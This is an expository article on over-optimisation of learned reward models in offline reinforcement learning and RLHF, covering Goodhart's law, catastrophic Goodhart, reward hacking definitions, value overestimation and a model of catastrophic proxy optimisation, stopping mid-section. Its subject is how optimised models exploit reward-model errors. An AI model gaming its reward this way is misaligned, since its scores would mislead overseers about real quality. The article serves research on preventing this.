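# Over-optimisation of learned reward models in offline reinforcement learning over structured outputs

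## Fixed datasets, learned rewards and structured outputs

A *reward model* is a machine-learning model that scores another system's outputs. Developers train it on data, most often people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, and then adjust the other system until its outputs score well. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helps its reader, so it is also called a *proxy reward*. *Over-optimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward stops rising or begins to fall. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised system scores well even on new examples, but its scores no longer track what people wanted.

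The problem is hard to avoid when the data is fixed or the output is structured. With fixed data, nobody can check a promising new output before the system commits to it. A *structured* output consists of many parts, so the possible outputs far outnumber those in any dataset, and almost all of their scores are extrapolations.

### Learning to act from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time. A *state* describes the situation at a given moment, an *action* is what the learner does in it, and a *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Each action earns a numerical *reward* $r(s,a)$ and leads to the next state under a *transition* rule. In the RLHF Book's thermostat example, the state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1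 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

Immediate reward is a poor guide by itself. Switching on the heater in a very cold room earns nothing at that moment and pays off later. A *value function* counts the later part as well:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

This is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

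A learner usually finds a policy by trial and error. In *offline reinforcement learning*, it has only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, and cannot try new actions. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded actions, such as a doctor, a website's old software or an earlier model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as settings that call for this approach. The environment in these settings includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately, and a learner that experiments freely can do real harm.

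A fixed dataset gives useful information about some policies and almost none about others. The *support* is the set of outputs that the behaviour policy could have produced. *Coverage* is the degree to which the dataset represents the outputs that a given policy would choose. A treatment that doctors gave twice in 10,000 cases is inside the support but has poor coverage. To improve on the behaviour policy, a learned policy must choose differently, so it encounters a different mix of states and actions from the one in its training data. This mismatch is called *distributional shift*.

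### Outputs with many parts

The simplest structured output is a combination of several choices, called *sub-actions*, that the learner makes at once. With $N$ sub-actions and $m$ options for each, there are $m^N$ combinations. A doctor who can give or withhold each of ten drugs has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible prescriptions, and with thirty drugs there are more than a billion. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated bodies whose joints each take one of several discrete settings. The action spaces have up to 38 sub-actions with 30 options each, or about $1.35 \times 10^{56}$ combinations. The datasets hold between 200,000 and 2 million recorded transitions.

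The number of possible outputs grows even faster for text. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) uses 10,000 as a round figure for the number of tokens the model can choose from at each step. With that many choices, there are $10^{400}$ possible replies of 100 tokens.

Multi-step plans, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, can be counted in the same way, so $b$ options at each of $H$ steps give $b^H$ plans. A distinctive practical feature of plans is that they can be judged before they are complete. A reader can assess the first three steps of a proof before the fourth is written, and tree-search methods rely on this to extend promising partial plans and drop the rest.

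A problem with many possible action sequences need not be hard. Jiang and Xie describe a toy problem with one state and two actions, where the number of action sequences doubles with every step. All of those sequences pass through the same state, so a moderately large dataset holds enough information to evaluate any policy. If the choices instead form a branching tree, each sequence leads to a different state, and no way of collecting data covers every path well. Text forms such a tree, because the state is everything written so far and two different openings never lead to the same state.

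When an action combines several sub-actions, many offline methods assume some independence in how the sub-actions contribute to the reward. If each contributed fully independently, a learner would need only one number per option, or 1,140 numbers for 38 joints with 30 settings each. Landers and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when sub-actions depend strongly on one another.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

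Human feedback on text usually arrives as comparisons: a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two outputs, and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that the probability of a choice depends on the two outputs' scores in this way:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

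If two outputs have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. The rater picks the higher-scoring output 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 95% of the time when it leads by 3 points.

To fit the model, write $y_c$ for the output that the rater chose and $y_r$ for the one that the rater rejected. Maximum likelihood asks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising

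$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

over the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A pair contributes 0.05 to the loss if the model puts the chosen output 3 points ahead, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 3.05 if it puts the chosen output 3 points behind. In practice, Lambert explains, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the finished text into a single number.

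This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every output's score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The loss also keeps falling as the margin on a recorded pair grows, without ever reaching a minimum, so a flexible model can become far more confident than one rater's choice warrants. The common remedy is to train for only one pass over the data. Most importantly for later optimisation, the loss includes only recorded pairs, so the score of any other output depends on how the network generalises. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, raters saw about 33,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine outputs for each, a very small sample of what a model could write in reply to a prompt.

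Reward learning also assumes that raters' choices arise from a "true reward", as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) states explicitly. If raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices, even with more data. Theoretical work mostly sets this difficulty aside to study the gap between the fitted reward and the true one.

A Bradley-Terry model scores finished outputs, whereas a *process reward model* scores each step of a partial solution, usually after training on labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect. Lambert distinguishes this from a value function, because a correct step has a good label but a low value if it belongs to an approach that will not solve the problem.

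### Turning scores into a policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to look for the output with the highest score. Nearly all practical methods hold back from this. They start from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the language model as it stood before this stage of training, and charge a price for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

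The *KL divergence*, measured in nats, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over outputs drawn from the new policy. If the new policy always gives one answer, and the reference policy gave that answer a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

This objective has an exact solution:

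$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the definition of $\pi^{*}$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. The exponential makes $\beta$ a powerful dial. At $\beta = 1$, an output that scores 2 points above another gains on it by a factor of about 7. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 485 million, and an error of 2 points in the reward model has the same effect as a real difference of 2 points.

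The three methods that recur most often in the literature approach this trade-off differently.

- *Best-of-N* leaves the model alone. It draws $N$ outputs from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. A larger $N$ means harder optimisation.
- Reinforcement learning against the reward model changes the model's parameters. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over many rounds. According to Lambert, this moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N does.
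- *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^{*}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels inside the Bradley-Terry loss, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) says that methods of the DPO family are generally easier to tune than reinforcement learning and need less compute. They can still over-optimise, because a DPO-trained policy carries an implicit reward fitted to the same comparisons as a separate reward model would be, with the same gaps in coverage.

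### In what sense human feedback is offline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of fitting a reward to people's judgements and optimising a model against it. The vocabulary of offline learning describes some aspects of this procedure well and others badly.

In the set-up of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), prompts come from some distribution, a behaviour policy writes the candidate replies, and the resulting set of labelled pairs stays fixed. The behaviour policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). It may then be the same as the reference policy, but it need not be, because developers often reuse comparisons between replies that other models wrote. As *RLHF Workflow* explains, this setting is offline because training may not query the source of the preferences any further. In the online alternative,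 as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, developers collect additional comparisons during training.

The transition rule is where the analogy loosens. Treat the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The next state is then the old text with one token appended, with no randomness and nothing to learn. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) both build their theory on a slightly wider class of problems with deterministic transitions. The RLHF Book goes further and treats a whole reply as a single action, which removes transitions altogether. (A conversation is a different matter, since what the user writes next is not under the model's control.)

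An offline learner in medicine knows neither the outcome of an untried treatment nor its reward. A language model's developer can generate as many new replies as the computing budget allows and see each in full, but cannot observe their true reward. Only human judgement can provide that, and the dataset contains a fixed amount of it. "Offline" here therefore means that the human feedback is fixed, so PPO counts as offline if its reward model stays frozen, even though it generates new text at every round.

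Sun concludes, optimistically, from the known transition that RLHF mostly avoids distributional shift, since the model trains on its own text. When a policy imitates expert decisions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states in its training data, the number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow with $T^2\epsilon$, because each mistake takes it into less familiar states. If the policy can train on the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only with $T\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1.

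That argument is correct about the states but doesn't address the reward. As Sun notes, the better bound requires an expert who can say what to do in the newly visited states. In RLHF, the reward model replaces the expert, but it was trained on the old policy's outputs. The distributional shift therefore moves from the policy to the reward model, which has to score text increasingly unlike anything the raters saw.

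### Why value functions fail differently

Much of offline reinforcement learning theory concerns errors in learned value functions, and not all of its lessons carry over to reward models, because the two kinds of model differ in what they train on.

A common method fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Using the function's own current estimates in the target is called *bootstrapping*. Landers and colleagues explain that, with a fixed dataset, the maximum runs over all actions, including ones that the data do not support, and so picks actions whose values the function overestimates. The overestimate then enters the target for the previous state and spreads to earlier states in the same way. A learner that could act would try the overestimated action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot.

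Errors of this kind can grow without limit even when no maximum is involved. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter model that can represent the true values perfectly. In a two-state example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The model assigns the value $w$ to state 1 and $2w$ to state 2, so $w = 0$ is correct. Both targets equal $2\gamma w$, and a least-squares fit with equal weight on the two states returns $\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma w$ as the new parameter. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each round multiplies the error by 1.14, and after twenty rounds it is almost fourteen times its initial size.

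By contrast, developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to recorded human choices, which do not change with the model's predictions. The resulting reward model can be badly wrong about an output, but repeated refitting does not spread the error to neighbouring outputs. PPO does train a value function, but on fresh samples scored by the reward model. These new data keep correcting the value function towards the proxy reward, but they do not correct the reward model's own errors. With both kinds of model, an optimiser then searches for high values, and the search does not separate accurate values from overestimates.

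### An example with two drugs

Suppose a doctor can give a patient drug A, drug B, neither or both. The true reward is 0 for neither and 3 for either drug alone, but −5 for both, because the drugs interact badly. The behaviour policy never prescribed both, so the dataset contains comparisons among only the other three options. Raters prefer either drug alone to no treatment 95% of the time, as a 3-point difference in reward implies, and split evenly between A and B.

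An additive reward model scores each drug separately and adds the scores. It fits these data perfectly with 3 points for A and 3 for B, so it predicts 6 for both together. An optimiser that searches all four prescriptions therefore picks both drugs, but their true reward is −5. If it searches only the support, it picks one drug and gets 3.

A more flexible model would not have solved the problem. We could add an interaction term that applies only when the patient takes both drugs, and its correct coefficient would be −11, since $3 + 3 - 11 = -5$. But the term equals zero in every recorded case, so coefficients of −11, 0 and +50 fit the data equally well. The dataset lacks the information needed to set the coefficient, so the model's form or training procedure determines the prediction for the combination without any warning.

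The KL penalty is a softer version of the restriction to the support. If the reference policy gives the combination a probability of exactly zero, the reweighted policy does too, whatever the reward model predicts. Language models seldom give any sequence a probability of exactly zero, so strictly their support contains nearly every sequence. In this example, the reference policy gives 33% each to neither, only A and only B, and 1% to both. The formula for $\pi^{*}$ then gives the following results for the additive model.

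| Penalty $\beta$ | Probability of both drugs | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 2.04 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 3% | 2.65 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 23% | 3.63 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 5.58 | −3.87 |

The predicted reward rises steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. The true reward rises a little at first, because mild optimisation mostly moves patients from no treatment to a single drug, and then falls sharply. Experiments with language models have found a similar rise and fall.

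Restricting the search can exclude a better treatment, and we can't tell from the dataset when this happens. If the drugs had worked well together, with a true reward of 8 for both, every recorded comparison could have been the same. The restricted search would again have returned a treatment with a true reward of 3, which is 5 points worse for the patient.

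## Theory of how maximisation selects errors

An optimiser that picks the output with the highest proxy score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Depending on the errors, the true reward may still rise by less than the proxy score, return to its starting level, or fall below that level. People call all of these outcomes Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur. Whether the errors are related to the true reward also matters a great deal.

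### Independent Gaussian error

Suppose that the true rewards $V$ of a reference policy's outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model adds an independent error $X$, also standard normal. The proxy score is $U = V + X$. It has variance 2, and half of that variance comes from the true reward, so the best estimate of $V$ for an output that scores $u$ is $u/2$. Best-of-N looks only at the proxy score, so the expected true reward of its choice is exactly half of the expected winning score. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, which gives

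$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{best of }100}] = \sqrt{2} \times 2.51 \approx 3.55, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best of }100}] \approx 1.77.$$

| $N$ | Expected proxy score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between the columns widens without limit, yet the true reward never falls. Noisier scores only slow its rise. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, true reward makes up only a tenth of the winning score on average, and the best of 100 has an expected true reward of 0.79. Independent noise of this kind therefore explains why a proxy overstates progress, but not why true reward would decline.

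Further gains in reward also require increasingly large divergence from the base policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models alignment as a choice among independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. It proves that a policy at KL divergence $K$ from a base policy that ignores reward can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so doubling this limit takes four times the divergence. It also proves a second limit that depends on the number of human comparisons. Best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6 nats, which gives a first limit of 2.69 when $\sigma = 1$. A perfect judge choosing among 100 outputs would gain 2.51, and the noisy judge above gains 1.77.

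Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be correlated with the true reward. Write $a$ for the variance of the true reward, $b$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance. Among outputs that score above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, the factor is again one half. They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ give $-0.25$, so every increase in selection lowers the true reward. The factor is constant in either case, so if rewards and errors are jointly Gaussian, the true reward can rise steadily or fall steadily as selection increases, but it cannot rise and then fall.

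Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between proxy and true reward among outputs above the threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. They call this case "benign" because the true reward keeps growing. A reward model's near-inability to rank its own top-scoring outputs is therefore not on its own evidence that optimisation is doing harm.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty offers no protection when the proxy scores of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed. For any target score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

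The proof builds such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose that a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x \ge 1$. A new policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of outputs and otherwise behaves as before raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that instead scores above 1,000,000 on one output in 100,000 also raises the average by about 15, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If scores exceeded $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, each policy would raise the average by about 10 and have a divergence of about 10 nats, so using rarer, higher-scoring outputs would not reduce the divergence.

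The second policy draws all but one in 100,000 outputs from the old distribution. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly affect its average. The policy then has a very high proxy reward but practically no true gain, which the authors call catastrophic Goodhart. The result is no worse than the reference policy, so it is catastrophic only relative to the gain in proxy reward.

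The theorem requires a heavy-tailed proxy with a finite average and a light-tailed true reward. Its version for language models also requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the finished text, both of which hold in ordinary RLHF. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. It proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other high-scoring policies exist too, and that the outcome of a real training run depends on its dynamics. A bounded reward function prevents the problem. A model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so strictly its scores can't be heavy-tailed, although they may look so over the range that matters.

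The same authors study a different optimiser, which keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Here they do assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and that its tail is sufficiently heavier. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the remaining outputs returns to the average of all outputs, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and carries no information about quality. Moderate thresholds can still help, so the average true reward may rise before it falls back.

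With light-tailed, independent error the picture reverses. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, and

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}.$$

If the error is independent of the true reward and the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is finite, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. The policy then earns the same true reward as if it had optimised $V$ itself at the same $\beta$, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward the policy earns grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

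Experiments also suggest that the reward models tested have light tails. On 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, though the evidence from random token strings was ambiguous. The best string found in a direct search for high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. However, a sample of 16,000 texts provides little evidence about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

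### Errors that fall on bad outputs

If the error is independent of the true reward, best-of-N and the KL-penalised policy cannot lower the expected true reward below that of the reference policy, whatever the tails of their distributions. Both methods multiply an output's probability by a weight that rises with its proxy score, and under independence, outputs with a higher true reward receive a higher weight on average.

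Some authors reserve the term *reward hacking* for this outcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The errors need not be large on average, or biased, for this to happen. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact, except on outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1. There it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from this noisy band, so selection cannot raise the true reward without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0. The correct value is 1, because outputs near the top of the band need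 a smaller error to reach the threshold.)

If we move the noisy band to outputs with a true reward between −3 and −1, the proxy is still correct on average at every level of quality, and its error is still light-tailed. Outputs that score above 1 now have an average true reward of 1.24. This average rises to 1.52 for outputs that score above 2, then falls to 0.46 above 3 and about −1.0 above 4, which is below the reference policy's average of 0. Most outputs with moderately high scores are good, because good outputs are common, but most with extreme scores are bad, since only bad outputs have errors large enough to produce such scores.

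A reward model trained on a fixed dataset plausibly has errors of this kind. The training data constrain its scores least on outputs unlike any in the dataset, as in the two-drug example, and most such outputs are bad. Kwa and colleagues propose that dependence between error and true reward explains the declines that experimenters have observed with apparently light-tailed reward models. They do not explain why outputs with large errors should have a low true reward.

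Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true reward can change as best-of-N draws more samples: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a decline from the first step. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Their main theorem is that any bounded, non-negative true reward changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows.

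That claim is too general. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the lower half of proxy scores and 1 from there up to the top 1%. Above that it is 0 again, except in the top 0.001%, where it is 1. The expected true reward is then 0.90 for the best of 10, 0.01 for the best of 1,000 and almost 1 for the best of a million, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds for best-of-N if the average true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it. This matters in practice because their method for choosing $N$ relies on the curve having a single peak.

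### A model of catastrophic selection

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that optimises a fixed proxy over a vast set of outcomes. A designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every outcome and gives the agent some information about it, for example through comparisons. The agent forms its proxy from this information. It then learns everything about its environment, including which outcomes it can bring about, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

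The authors compare this agent with two ignorant ones. The first knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It has little effect, so it gets roughly the reward that the world already offers. The authors call the best such result the *contemporary value*. The second agent understands the environment perfectly but optimises an arbitrary reward, and its result is the *primordial value*. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. The authors define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold between the two values.

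Their first theorem gives the amount of information that the designer must supply to avoid one:

$$\text{bits required} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \times \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under an arbitrary objective. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability $q$. The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest average probability, across environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so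 the designer must supply at least 2.3 million comparisons.

The attainability term is so large because the designer communicates before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. Naming one good outcome takes few bits, but that outcome will almost certainly be unattainable. The agent works down its ranking until it finds an outcome it can attain. When attainability is one in a million, it typically passes about a million entries first, so the ranking has to be reliable over that whole range.

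The theorem depends on strong conditions: the proxy stays fixed, the agent optimises it exactly, and the true reward depends only on the outcome and is unrelated to which outcome distributions are attainable. The rewards of different outcomes are also independent, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this last condition by grouping outcomes into cells that share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large, but they assume that an environment makes either all or none of the outcomes in a cell attainable. A broad cell, such as "the power stays on and the safety systems still work", might be attainable in nearly every environment through different detailed outcomes, and the requirement would then be small.

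How the theorem applies to language models also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the text itself, a model can write any string, so attainability is 1 and the theorem requires only 2.3 bits. The requirement becomes demanding when outcomes include the later effects of an agent's actions. Aouad and colleagues instead adapt the set-up to text by treating only a small fraction of all responses as admissible for each prompt.

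The fall below the starting level follows from the assumption that ordinary behaviour is much better than the typical result of capable optimisation for an arbitrary goal. This is plausible for text because a reference policy writes fluent replies and almost all possible strings are gibberish. Weak optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer may send, some proxy and some level of KL-penalised optimisation beat the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. In their proof, optimising a proxy with independent noise improves true reward at first, in proportion to how much true reward varies among those policies. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or when to stop optimising.

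### Repeated maximisation in value functions

A best-of-N choice takes one maximum, whereas fitting a value function by bootstrapping takes one at every step. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a source of systematic overestimation. Suppose that $n$ actions have the same true value, and that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The errors average zero, but the largest estimate is too high by an average of

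$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The bias is a third of $\varepsilon$ for two actions and 82% of $\varepsilon$ for ten. It is greatest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the rest that the errors cannot change which action is ranked first.

The target for the previous state includes this overestimate, and the maximum there adds another. With ten actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a discount factor of 0.95 and no rewards, one update produces a bias of 0.08. The bias is 0.62 ten steps back and approaches 1.55 as the number of steps grows, which is more than fifteen times the largest error in any single estimate. In Thrun and Schwartz's experiments with a simulated robot, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. They calculated that, for a path of 60 steps with five actions per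 step, errors must stay below about 0.009 for learning to succeed in their worst-case setting.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that neither independence nor randomness is necessary. If all actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average but not all correct, the largest estimate is too high, whatever caused the errors. A uniform overestimate would be harmless, since it would leave the ranking of actions unchanged. In practice the bias differs between states and actions. On two Atari video games where the overestimation was extreme, scores fell when it began.

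Joint actions make overestimation worse because the maximum is taken over so many candidates. Uniformly distributed errors cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, but normal errors have no upper bound. When all true values are equal and the errors are independent and standard normal, the expected overestimate is 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and 3.25 for the 1,024 combinations of ten drugs.

Adding up a separate estimate for each sub-action reduces the number of errors but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose there are 38 joints with 30 settings each, and each of the 1,140 estimates has an independent standard normal error. A combination chosen at random has a typical error of $\sqrt{38} \approx 6.2$. The maximiser picks the most overestimated setting for every joint, with an average error of 2.04 per joint, so its total error averages $38 \times 2.04 \approx 78$. This total grows in proportion to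 the number of sub-actions, while the typical error of a random combination grows only with the square root.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt and colleagues extended to deep networks, uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. An error that causes an action to be chosen is then not especially likely to recur in its valuation. This greatly reduced overestimation on Atari games, where the learner kept collecting new experience. But two models trained on the same fixed dataset lack data on the same combinations, so their errors on those combinations may well be similar.

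### Proxies that no optimiser can exploit

The results so far concern particular errors and optimisers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies would be safe under any optimiser in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

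One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and nothing otherwise, averages 1.2 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

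Their main theorem generalises this. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it visits each state-action pair. If the available policies fill a region with some volume and two linear functions increase in different directions, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. An unhackable proxy must therefore either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant. This still holds when only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward are considered, or only those within a given KL divergence of a typical language model, because each of these sets also fills a volume.

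Skalse and colleagues proved that finite sets of policies are less restrictive, allowing proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies of different true reward, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse their order or treat them as equal.

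The theorem implies that a learned reward model is almost certainly hackable, but it doesn't measure how likely or severe the damage is. The Gaussian proxy at the start of this section is hackable because it ranks many pairs of outputs wrongly, yet best-of-N against it improves the true reward at every $N$. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. They suggest weighting each wrongly ranked pair by the probability that an optimiser encounters it.

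That probability depends on the training algorithm and the origin of the errors, both of which the models in this section mostly take as given. They replace the training algorithm with an exact maximiser, a reweighting formula or a threshold, but gradient-based training takes many small steps and may never find the extreme outputs on which a theorem relies. Kwa and colleagues assume a distribution for the errors, and Marklund and colleagues limit the information behind the proxy, but neither group derives a neural network's errors from the comparisons used to train it. Without such a derivation, we can't tell from the size of a dataset alone where true reward will peak under optimisation against a given reward model, or whether it will then fall below its starting value.

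## Theory of what staying close to the data guarantees

Theorists can prove a bound on how far a learned policy falls short of a comparison policy that the dataset represents well. If the optimiser maximises the fitted reward directly, the data must cover every policy it might choose. Data covering only the comparison policy are enough for a pessimistic optimiser, which uses a low estimate of an output's reward where the data leave that reward uncertain.

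### Coverage coefficients

To turn coverage into a number, we compare how often a policy chooses an output with how often the behaviour policy $\pi_D$ chose it. For a problem with a single decision, the basic *coverage coefficient* in Jiang and Xie's survey is the largest such ratio:

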